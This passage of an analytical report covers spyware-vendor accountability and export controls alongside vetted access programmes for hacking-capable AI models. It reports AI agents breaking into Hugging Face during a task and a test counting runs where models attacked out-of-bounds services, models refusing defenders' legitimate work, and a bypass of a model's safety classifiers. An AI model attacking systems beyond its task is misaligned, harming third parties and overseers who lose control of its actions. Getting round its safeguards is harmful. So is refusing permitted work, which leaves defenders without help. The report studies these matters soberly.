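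Apple dropped its own suit against NSO in 2024 for much the same reason (Smalley 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). Natalia Krapiva of Access Now told Smalley that demanding such disclosure would lead to "complete impunity" for the industry. That overstates it, since courts can hear technical evidence under seal or appoint an expert to examine it. But the plaintiff has to trust those arrangements with methods it also uses to defend itself against foreign intelligence services, and both Apple and WhatsApp chose not to.

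Individual victims have done worse in court than platforms. On 30 September 2026 a Californian court dismissed a suit by journalists at El Faro, a Salvadoran news outlet, whose phones Pegasus had attacked at least 226 times. Smalley (2026) reports in *Judge dismisses spyware case brought by Salvadoran journalists targeted with Pegasus* that they had failed to show that the case belonged in California. Their lawyers intend to appeal, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Court Dismisses Journalists’ Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group*. British courts have been more receptive, at least to claims against spyware customers. Pundyk (2026) explains in *U.K. Supreme Court Opens Door for Spyware Victims to Sue Foreign States* that the UK Supreme Court held that Bahrain had no immunity from a suit by exiled dissidents over spyware used in Britain.

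The lawsuits also keep testing NSO's claim that only its customers operate Pegasus, and Poland, a customer under its previous government, has now questioned that claim too. On 2 December 2026, just after prosecutors had charged nine people over the use of Pegasus, Prime Minister Donald Tusk said that NSO had had full access to what the previous government collected with it (Starks, 2026, *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*). Tusk gave no evidence in that statement, and he is both a victim and a political opponent of the people under investigation. If he is right, NSO could have seen misuse that its contracts oblige it to stop.

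### The Pall Mall Process

No single country can regulate a vendor that can move abroad, which is a good argument for an international effort like the Pall Mall Process. Its second conference, in Paris in April 2025, brought together 45 states and international organisations, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *Pall Mall Process* (2025). The conference produced the voluntary Code of Practice for States, which now has 27 signatories.

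The Code treats each signatory state as both a regulator of the trade and a customer. Aude Géry, a French scholar of international law writing for the British think tank RUSI, points out that accountability may mean different things in each role. As a regulator, a state should screen each export, publish guidance for exporters, and penalise irresponsible vendors through measures such as prosecution or financial and travel restrictions. It should also share good practice with other states so that firms have less reason to relocate.

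As a customer, a state should limit hacking tools to lawful and necessary purposes, record who authorises each use, and let a judge, legislature or other independent body review it. It should assess vendors' human rights records before buying and consider excluding those that fall short. It should also look for ways to stop officials with offensive hacking skills from using them irresponsibly after they leave government. That recommendation fits the case of Peter Williams, although his theft was not yet public at the time.

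Of the 47 practices that the UK government lists in the Code, 17 call only for states to "explore" a measure, such as excluding bad vendors from procurement, checking on customers, or being open about export decisions. A government could follow these 17 without changing its policies.

Governments then adopted guidelines for companies on 11 November 2026, after a consultation that closed in December 2025. The guidelines ask firms that make, sell or finance hacking tools to vet customers, build in technical safeguards, monitor for abuse, and halt sales and support when serious misuse is a credible risk. *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* (Martin, 2026) reports that 14 of the 43 countries at the conference endorsed them, including the United States, Germany, Italy and Japan. No companies signed, and there are no penalties. Any pressure would have to come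 from governments that buy the tools or license their export.

Access Now had wanted compulsory "kill switches" that would let a vendor disable its product, and stronger due diligence. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, an American think tank, thought the final text balanced human rights and national security better than the drafts had. Starks (2026) reports in *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* that she also said nobody has a clear way to track what signatories do at home. The guidelines are less than a month old, so it is too early to fault them for a lack of results. The Code has been in place for twenty months, and no vendor is known to have lost a sale because of it.

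### Which measures cost a vendor something

The table takes each measure with the vendor it affected most.

| Measure | Vendor | What changed | How we know | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy withdraws global licence, 2016 | Hacking Team | Needed permission for each country outside the EU | Company statements, later samples | The 2015 leak |
| German criminal case, from 2019 | FinFisher | Business closed | Insolvency, charges | Few |
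| Israel's shorter list, 2021 | NSO | Lost markets | Press reports, NSO's stated focus on NATO | US blacklist |
| US Entity List, 2021 | NSO | Losses, layoffs, failed sale | Credit rating, sworn testimony | Israeli cut, bad publicity |
| US purchasing order, 2023 | Paragon | US contract delayed, perhaps Italy dropped | Contract records, Paragon's statements | Embarrassment |
| US sanctions, 2024 | Intellexa | Activity dipped, then resumed | Server tracking | Publicity |
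| WhatsApp judgment, 2025 | NSO | About $4.4 million in damages, a ban from WhatsApp | Court records | None for the damages |
| Pall Mall Code, 2025 | None known | None known | No reporting system | |

The measures that hurt vendors most affected the whole company, such as a prosecutor freezing its accounts or a blacklist scaring off its lenders and suppliers. A refused licence blocks only one sale. FinFisher is the clearest case because it is the only one of these firms that closed, and its closure followed directly from the investigation. NSO's losses are almost as well documented, but it is harder to link them to any one measure because several governments and companies were acting against it at once.

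There is much less evidence that vendors behaved better. The best example is Paragon's break with Italy, but Paragon had an American contract to protect. Elsewhere, measures that reduced a vendor's income may also have made it less willing to lose its remaining customers. NSO, for example, was short of money by 2022, which gave it a reason to keep governments that paid on time.

This comparison is biased against licences in one respect, because bankruptcies and court judgments leave records but prevented infections do not. When officials refuse an export, or a vendor drops a doubtful customer because it expects a refusal, laboratories have no infected phone to find. Licensing offices could correct this bias by publishing refusals with the product and the reason, even a year or two later. The Code only asks them to explore something similar.

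## Vetted access to frontier models built for hacking work

A company has to decide whether it wants a customer before an export official can rule on the sale. AI developers began making that decision in earnest in 2026, because their safeguards were blocking security professionals as well as criminals. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", a request that could come from someone who means to fix the flaws or someone who means to exploit them. When the request doesn't show which, the developer has to consider who sent it.

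### OpenAI's programme, February to November 2026

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February, alongside GPT‑5.3‑Codex, then its strongest model for security work. Classifiers screened everyone's requests for signs of hacking, and OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* warned developers that they might flag legitimate work as an attack and reroute it to the older GPT‑5.2. Users who verified their identity had requests rerouted less often. Research teams that needed a more permissive model could ask to join a separate, invitation-only track.

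In April OpenAI produced GPT‑5.4‑Cyber, a version of GPT‑5.4 fine-tuned to refuse less and to analyse compiled programs without their source code, which malware analysts often have to do. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) promised to extend the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, but the new model went only to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described the change as a move from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them. OpenAI said it did not think it should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and wanted to use objective criteria, such as the identity checks that banks make, which it hoped to automate.

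GPT‑5.5‑Cyber followed in May. OpenAI had trained it mainly to be more permissive, not more skilled. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates this with a published flaw in React, a common toolkit for building websites. The ordinary GPT‑5.5 refused to write an exploit for it. The version for verified users provided a working exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on. When asked to run the exploit against a live website, that version refused, while GPT‑5.5‑Cyber built the attack and tested it on a local server.

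That last request included a domain name but no information about its owner. The model treated the customer as authorized, presumably because OpenAI had already checked them. Preventing unauthorized attacks therefore depends on that check, which can establish who somebody is but not whether they may attack a particular website.

According to CyberMaterial, OpenAI released the full GPT‑5.5‑Cyber to about 30 partners in June. In August, OpenAI released GPT‑5.6‑Cyber and divided the programme, by then called Daybreak, into the Blue and Red tiers. It released GPT‑6 Cyber to a select group of Red customers on 5 November and says the rest of the tier will get it within weeks.

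The programme has broadened access at its lower levels and become more selective at the highest, and its criteria have moved away from the April principles. OpenAI now considers, among other things, an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which someone at the company has to judge because an identity check can't measure it.

### Anthropic's one model under two names

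In April, Anthropic announced that eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, would use Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release, to find flaws in their own software (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access. By June the company was expanding the project to roughly 200 partners (Tolomia, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*, 2026). Around the same time, Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such a model.

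On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. It set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A user who gets slightly past the classifiers should then reach only the harmless requests in this margin, and would need a much better trick to reach the dangerous ones. As a result, the classifiers sometimes block ordinary programmers' work.

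Stealing the weights would have different consequences under this design than under OpenAI's. GPT‑5.6‑Cyber has its own weights, with most of the refusals trained out. Anyone who stole the weights of Fable 5 would also have those of Mythos 5, because the classifiers are not part of the weights. The stolen model would keep the refusals that Anthropic trains into it, but the public product needs as much protection from theft as the restricted one.

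In August Anthropic began letting business customers scan their code with Claude Mythos 5 through a product called Claude Security, which returns a list of flaws and suggested fixes. Customers never prompt Mythos itself. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest situation is when a user has direct access and can try to steer the model towards harm. Claude Security works well for a company that wants its software repaired, but it doesn't help a penetration tester, who needs the exploit.

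### What the tiers demand and unlock

In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its separate scheme for verified security professionals and created three tiers. All three include Mythos 5.1, so a customer who moves up gets the same model with fewer blocks. OpenAI's higher tier also adds models that the lower one lacks. The table is based on OpenAI's rules at the end of November and, for Anthropic, on a summary on the Korean developers' forum PyTorchKR, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026).

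| Tier | Who can get it | What it demands | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Adults, companies, governments | Identity or organisation checks, and a hardware security key for individuals | Fewer refusals on some general models, for work such as malware analysis and incident response |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | A company-wide login with a compulsory second proof of identity | Fewer refusals on the newest general models, plus GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, for authorised attacks |
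| OpenAI: GPT‑6 Cyber | Red organisations with separate approval | Red's rules, plus requests from listed network addresses only | The strongest specialised model |
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Data retention, and phishing-resistant login by 15 December 2026 | Fewer blocks, for monitoring, incident response and malware analysis |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations | Data retention and stricter checks | Fewer blocks again, for penetration testing |
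| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Former Glasswing members, among others | Data retention and the strictest checks | The fewest blocks |

Most of these rules protect the account, because a criminal who can't pass the checks may try to take over the login of someone who has. Users must connect from listed network addresses, so a stolen password for GPT‑6 Cyber is of little use elsewhere. OpenAI also leaves reduced refusals switched off until an administrator enables them for particular staff or projects, so a bank can enable them for only its security team.

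Some businesses ask AI companies to keep no copy of their requests, an arrangement known as zero data retention. Anthropic does not allow this in its programme, and approval for OpenAI's Daybreak does not include it. Without records, a developer would have little chance of noticing a customer who broke the rules gradually.

### Figures that the developers give for the restrictions

Anthropic justified withholding Mythos Preview by citing the thousands of serious flaws the model had found, nearly all without human guidance. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws by the time the project expanded.

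OpenAI's researchers used GPT‑6 Cyber to write working exploits for 948 flaws in Linux, 588 of them previously unknown, according to the journalist Shao. Each exploit could give someone with an ordinary account full control of the machine. The researchers produced more than five times as many exploits as a July study had with GPT‑5.6 Sol. The model also found 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, rated high severity. Mozilla has fixed many of them.

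OpenAI's June and November scores on ExploitGym, which measures how often a model can turn a known flaw into a working exploit, are not comparable. In June, the full GPT‑5.5‑Cyber scored 39.5%. In November, OpenAI reported 48.5% for GPT‑6 Cyber and only 32.1% for GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, although it had said in August that GPT‑5.6‑Cyber did better than GPT‑5.5‑Cyber. The likely explanation is that by August OpenAI had switched to its own new, more tightly isolated version of the test. The two November scores can be compared with each other.

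OpenAI rates both GPT‑6 Cyber and GPT‑6 Astra, the general model it is built on, as Critical for cybersecurity, the top level of its internal risk scale. Astra is available to ordinary customers with standard safeguards. OpenAI says GPT‑6 Cyber does better on most hacking tasks, but Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model*, reports that Irregular, an outside AI security lab, found the two broadly comparable except on long tasks with many steps. If Irregular is right, vetting mainly controls who can use a model that refuses fewer hacking requests, since ordinary customers can already use a model with most of the same skill, behind safeguards.

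The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Fable 5's safeguard classifiers and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, according to Anthropic, which gives no figures from the tests. That finding supports releasing Fable 5 to the public, but it is little help in judging how dangerous Mythos 5 would be in the wrong hands. The evidence above on that danger comes from the companies that built the models and want to sell them. The flaws the models found are better evidence than their scores, because Mozilla and the Linux developers had to confirm and fix them.

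### Twenty customers chosen in Washington

In June 2026 the US government helped choose customers for frontier models. OpenAI said on 26 June that, at the Trump administration's request, it would at first release GPT‑5.6 Sol only to a small group of partners. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the government approved each of the roughly 20 partners by name. On the same day the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations, two weeks after the export directive that had made the company suspend it.

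Sol was a general model with its safeguards on, and OpenAI said it did not cross the company's own risk threshold. A presidential order earlier that month had set up a voluntary process in which the government could examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, but officials were still working out how it would run. OpenAI complied but said such a process should not become "the long-term default", as ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reported. OpenAI didn't name the partners, so outsiders couldn't judge whether officials had chosen better than the company would have.

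Sol was at first limited to 20 customers that the government approved. It went on general release in July, and from 10 August anyone who passed OpenAI's own checks for Daybreak Blue could use it without the outer safeguards. Private individuals could apply by filling in a form. These changes took place within seven weeks.

### Misuse, bypasses and a model that left its test

OpenAI's programme announcements of February, April, May and August mention no customer that it removed for misuse, and they don't give the number of applicants it refused. The lack of reported removals is weak evidence that customers use the models properly, because only the developers can see the logs and the programme is less than a year old. Even NSO, a company not known for openness, used to publish the value of the sales it had refused.

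None of the failures that the companies have described involved a dishonest customer. In June, researchers at Amazon got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws. It also wrote code to exploit one of them. The government responded with the export directive. Anthropic then tested weaker models, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that every one could produce the same exploit code. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who reviewed an analysis of the research, also found no risk beyond those that other public models pose. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more innocent programming requests.

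In a more serious incident in July, AI agents that OpenAI was running in its own test environments broke into Hugging Face while pursuing a task OpenAI had given them. OpenAI said that GPT‑5.6‑Cyber was not involved. Vetting customers could not have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI itself was using the agents.

OpenAI built a test from the episode. It gives a model a hard assignment, surrounds it with easily hacked services that are out of bounds, and counts the runs in which the model attacks one. Without any safety instructions, GPT‑5.6‑Cyber went out of bounds in 5.51% of runs and GPT‑6 Cyber in 0.07%. With instructions, GPT‑6 Cyber's rate fell to zero. Riley also reports that OpenAI was opening GPT‑5.6‑Cyber to every Red customer while it restricted GPT‑6 Cyber to a few, so for now most of them have the model that goes out of bounds more often. GPT‑6 Cyber would do more damage in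 the hands of a criminal, and OpenAI evidently considers that the larger risk.

Even perfect obedience has a limit here, because a dishonest researcher can set a scope that includes somebody else's network.

### Defenders who met refusals

Defenders have mostly complained about models refusing to help them. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI acknowledged that even approved researchers had met persistent refusals from GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, which it had created to refuse less.

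In one example OpenAI published, a user asked for a Mac program that reads the browser's saved cookies without triggering the system's password prompt. GPT‑5.5‑Cyber declined and GPT‑5.6‑Cyber agreed. Such requests are hard to judge because a tester might want the program to show a client what an intruder could take, while a thief would want it to steal the cookies. In a testimonial OpenAI published, Jared Atkinson of the security firm SpecterOps said the newer model had finished in under a day work that earlier models had failed to resolve after weeks of occasional effort. He credited better reasoning as well as fewer refusals.

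Neither company lets independent researchers apply as individuals for the tier meant for penetration testing. A freelance tester in Singapore can hold a government licence to sell penetration tests and still be unable to apply for Daybreak Red, unless OpenAI accepts her as a business. OpenAI has made a few exceptions, but nobody can apply for one. Applicants who fail verification get a notice, and OpenAI advises them to review the requirements and follow its instructions. This system favours large firms, which are easier to identify and have more to lose, but people working on their own have also found many useful flaws in the United States.

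### The comparison with spyware vendors

A developer that hosts its model can monitor how customers use it, which spyware vendors say they cannot do. NSO, for example, claims not to see whom its customers are investigating as they do it. OpenAI and Anthropic can record requests and stop answering them, as Anthropic did for every customer in June. By contrast, Fortra and its partners have spent years chasing cracked copies of Cobalt Strike that nobody can switch off.

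But the developer controls only the model, and customers keep what it writes. An employee of an approved customer could sell an exploit, much as Peter Williams sold Trenchant's, without access to the model's weights, and closing the account afterwards would not recover the exploit. Products that return only repairs reduce this risk, though a description of an unfixed flaw is also useful to an attacker.

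Outsiders would also find it harder to catch someone abusing an AI model. Citizen Lab and Amnesty could expose NSO's customers because Pegasus leaves traces on the victim's phone that lead back to NSO. An exploit does not usually reveal whether a model helped write it, or which one. The victim would probably see only the attack, and the evidence of the model's role would be on the developer's servers.

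The high price of spyware helped screen buyers, since few besides governments could afford NSO's contracts. GPT‑6 Cyber costs $20 per million input tokens and $100 per million output tokens, which a small criminal group could afford, so screening depends entirely on the approval process.

The people who approve customers work for the company that wants to sell to them, as they did at Hacking Team. OpenAI is competing with Anthropic and Google for security business, and in 2026 it hired a chief revenue officer from the security industry. Google gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without the security safeguards, so an applicant rejected by one company can try another. Israel's export authority reviews NSO's individual customers, but normally no export authority does this for the AI companies.

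But OpenAI has less reason than Hacking Team did to keep a doubtful customer. Hacking Team was reluctant to give up Ethiopia's money, but a single security customer matters far less to a company of OpenAI's size, which would suffer badly if its model caused a public disaster. Commercial pressure is more likely to affect how quickly OpenAI approves thousands of ordinary applicants, most of whom no one will have time to examine closely.

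## When an AI model or its derivative counts as an export

Officials can require an export licence only when they can identify both an item and an export. Selling a trojan on a disk to a foreign buyer involves both. A model that stays on its developer's servers is harder to classify, because the item could be the weights, the answers, or the use of the running model. Fine-tuning raises the further question of whether the changed model keeps the legal status of the original.

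### The entry for closed weights

BIS first put AI models on the American export control list in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The new entry, numbered ECCN 4E091, was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which dealt mostly with chips. BIS reasoned in the rule's preamble that advanced models could support powerful hacking operations and help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction (reproduced in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025).

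The entry covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces the related provisions. Exporters needed a licence to send these weights anywhere in the world. Companies from the United States and 18 partner countries could use an exception if they stored the weights securely, but BIS would normally refuse a licence to anyone else. BIS waived the licence requirement for permanent employees of companies from those countries, so an American laboratory could let its foreign engineers work on its weights.

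BIS in effect set the threshold at 10²⁶ training operations or the number needed to match the most capable model whose weights were already public, as judged by widely used benchmarks, whichever was higher. As open models improved, the threshold could rise, and BIS would have controlled only the closed models ahead of them.

BIS did not control weights that anybody could obtain freely, however capable the model, as Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* confirms. *The open weight paradox* quotes BIS's explanation that the economic and social benefits of letting people publish weights outweighed the risks for the time being. As with Metasploit, a developer who would have needed a licence to send a file to one foreign customer could post it for everybody without one.

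A model tuned from controlled weights therefore stayed controlled. For foreign-made weights, the provisions were explicit that neither fine-tuning nor quantization (compressing a model so that it runs on less hardware) removed the control. A model tuned from published weights stayed uncontrolled unless the tuning exceeded a compute limit tied to the compute used to train the original, which fine-tuning almost never reaches. So a derivative had the same status as the original model, whatever the tuning had taught it. The private copy of WormGPT that its creator sold for about €5,000 would have needed no licence under 4E091, because he had built it on a small model that anyone could download.

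The rule never took effect in practice. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to withdraw the rule two days before that date. It stayed in the regulations, unenforced, until BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026. That left no entry written for model weights on the American list.

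### The directive of 12 June 2026

By then the government had already used export law against two models, without relying on 4E091. The episode began soon after Anthropic released Fable 5, when Amazon's researchers found a way past the model's safeguards. Accounts of the next step differ. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, said that the bypass gave users a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it.

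Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to its chief executive, Dario Amodei. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, quotes the letter's central requirement that, until further notice, Anthropic apply for a licence before exporting "the Mythos or Fable models" to any destination, or to any "foreign person" wherever located. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) says the company had 90 minutes to comply.

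Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report. But Anthropic said the letter contained no specific details of the government's concern.

American export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, called a "deemed export". Anthropic therefore could not comply with the order just by blocking foreign internet addresses. It needed to know every user's nationality, and the order also covered its own foreign employees. It could not check this within hours, so it switched both models off for everyone. It has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect citizenship and nationality data. If it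 does, it could respond to a similar order by blocking only foreigners.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same night, objected that the flaws the model had found were minor and already known. The company's later tests supported that objection by showing that weaker models could write the same exploit code.

These tests, which Anthropic ran itself, indicate that the reported bypass gave an attacker nothing new. They don't rule out that someone could have extended it into something worse, which may have been what worried officials. The opinion of the government's own testers at CAISI matters more, and Anthropic reports that they thought highly of both the old safeguards and the improved ones. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks and not on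 a phone call. When a member asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI (S&P Global, 2026). If Anthropic and Kessler have both described CAISI's work accurately, the government acted against safeguards that its own specialists came to rate highly.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds that Lutnick cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation also lets BIS tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular item when there is an unacceptable risk that the item will be diverted to the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

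Officials call the second kind of notice an "is informed" letter. It takes effect immediately, without public rulemaking, and BIS has often used it to stop chip sales to China. But according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, this order was unprecedented in its breadth because it put a product off limits to every foreigner in the world.

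Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the legal framework at least plausible, but how plausible depends on whether the control applies to weights, answers or access. Weights fit export law best because they are a file that someone could send abroad. But customers who type questions into Fable never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would have affected few people beyond Anthropic's foreign staff, some of whom the company might have needed to repair the safeguards.

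A model's answers can also be controlled exports. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that export law controls information based on its subject, whether an engineer or a model wrote it. The Law Reform Institute asked models from four American developers plain questions, without trying to bypass their safeguards. Every model produced information that probably counted as controlled military data in at least one category of weapon. Nobody tested the answers by building anything from them, so the results show only what the models would write.

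On this argument the developer is the exporter, because it decides who may use the system. Civil penalties do not depend on fault, so being tricked by a user would not automatically excuse the developer. The exclusion for published information doesn't always cover a model's answers, even if the model learned everything from public sources. An answer written for one customer has not been published, and it may combine scattered facts into something no source contained.

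This gives the government its best case for the June order. If Fable could release controlled know-how to a foreigner whenever its safeguards failed, and the safeguards were unreliable, then blocking all foreigners was a way to prevent unlawful exports. The case depends on how reliable the safeguards were, which the two sides disputed.

The claim that access is itself an export is much harder to defend:

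- BIS had taken the opposite view. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, still on its website in June, it treated the use of software on a remote server as no export if no code or technology changed hands.
- In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. Members would hardly have needed to do so if BIS already had it. (This point is weaker than the first, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to settle a doubt.)
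- The regulation concerns particular countries and their intelligence services, but Lutnick applied it to Canadians and Danes.
- American law defines "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not identify any item for which the models were needed.

Two Democrats and two Republicans also raised a procedural objection in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026). They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 statute sets for emerging technologies, and whether it had evaluated other companies' models against the same standard. Kessler said in July that an "is informed" letter does not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. That describes the practice under the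 regulation, but it doesn't answer whether the department followed the process in the statute.

A court might have settled some of this. Legion, a legal-technology company whose Canadian developers had lost access to Fable, sued in June, arguing that no existing classification covers access to a model in the cloud, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Anthropic disputed the order but complied without suing, and HSF Kramer thought complying might be quicker than litigation. As a result, BIS's reading of the law remains untested, and the agency can use it again in the next case.

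The chip rule of November 2026 takes a more careful approach to remote users. BIS now requires a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the exporter knows the centre will supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The control applies to the chips, which cross a border, and the remote customer matters only as part of the chips' end use. BIS cannot do the same for a model that runs in Virginia, because nothing has left the country for it to attach a condition to.

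### The terms on which the controls ended

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his finding that talks had "yielded significant progress" and reports that he judged the safeguards appropriate. He lifted the licence requirement for sharing Mythos 5 with organisations on an attached list, including their foreign employees, and with Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed under export controls for four more days.

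Mythos, the less guarded version, came back first. That order makes sense if the government was controlling who used the model, because it knew which organisations would be using Mythos and could not know who would be using Fable. It would make no sense as a control on weights, which are the same in both.

Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable the next day. Anthropic trained a new classifier against the bypass and said it would give government evaluators early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, with its own staff on hand. It also promised to report serious bypasses quickly, let officials test the fixes, provide computing power for joint research, and help write a voluntary industry standard.

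Some of this continued work that Anthropic had been doing with the government for nearly two years. The commitments concern what the developer does before it has any customers, and they would apply equally well to a model sold only to Americans. None of them resembles the conditions on an ordinary export licence, which covers a named user and purpose.

Anthropic also proposed a scoring method for bypasses, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The score would depend on how much more a bypass lets a user do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it unlocks, how much work an attacker needs to do, and how easily other people could find the method. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would have scored close to zero on the first criterion. An agreed scale would have been useful on 12 June, though the companies drafting this one sell the products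 whose bypasses it would score.

The President's order of 2 June had set up a voluntary review and stated that approval was not mandatory. In R Street Institute's *The Fable fiasco*, critics said the directive amounted to mandatory approval anyway, with less process. Kessler nearly agreed about its effect when he told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary route. The government finished its framework for that route in August but does not plan to publish it, and the framework apparently leaves out open-weight models, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead identify the technical features that worry it and publish a control in a category the regulations reserve for new items. Developers could then know before a release whether they needed a licence.

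### Are weights speech?

Requiring a licence to publish something raises a constitutional problem that requiring a licence to sell a machine does not. In the 1990s the American government treated encryption as a controlled export. Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to share an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper describing it, and the State Department refused him permission. As Lawfare recounts, a district court held that both the paper and the source code were speech under the First Amendment. An appeals panel agreed about the code in 1999, but the full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its encryption rules before a rehearing took place. Like Legion's suit, Bernstein's left no binding precedent.

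Lawyers disagree about whether the same reasoning protects weights. Programmers can read source code and use it to explain ideas to each other, but nobody reads a list of several hundred billion numbers. An opposing essay in Lawfare argues that language models have a clear claim to be "pure speech" because they model human expression, so the government would have to meet the strictest constitutional test before restricting them. That argument seems too broad, since a file does not become speech merely because it was made from speech. Still, a researcher who publishes weights for others to study is closer to Bernstein's position than a company that sells them privately to one foreign client is.

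In 2025, BIS avoided the question of whether model weights are speech by exempting published weights from its controls. A government that wanted to license open cyber models, which nobody can recall once they are released, could not avoid it. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing scheme should include First Amendment protections even though that question is unsettled. The Supreme Court described such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which required film censors to decide quickly and justify any refusal in court. Lutnick's letter had no end date and put the burden of applying on Anthropic, so a court that regarded the models as speech would probably have struck it down.

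### When tuning makes a new model

Lutnick's order listed the controlled models by name, so it is unclear whether a version that Anthropic had tuned and renamed would have needed a licence. The order was addressed only to Anthropic, so it did not cover GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, which OpenAI had trained specifically to refuse less. Three other texts offer general tests, though they serve different purposes.

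In the US rule of January 2025, BIS set a 25 per cent limit on fine-tuning at foreign data centres approved to receive advanced chips. Outside the partner countries, these centres could not train a model covered by 4E091, but they could fine-tune one if the tuning used no more than a quarter of the original training operations. The limit determined where fine-tuning could take place and did not exempt the resulting model from control.

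The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models cover who is responsible for a model, not exports. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of such a model must document it, and the provider of a very powerful one must also assess and reduce serious risks. Someone who modifies another company's model generally becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the Act's compute threshold instead. That threshold is 10²⁵ operations for the most powerful class of model.

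China's draft export controls of 16 October 2026 set thresholds for scale, but also have separate entries for technology that generates malicious code or discovers vulnerabilities. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft lists 23 AI technologies and covers the deployment of restricted models overseas. Unlike Lutnick's June controls, it does not cover access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It would also exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplify licences for open-source exports.

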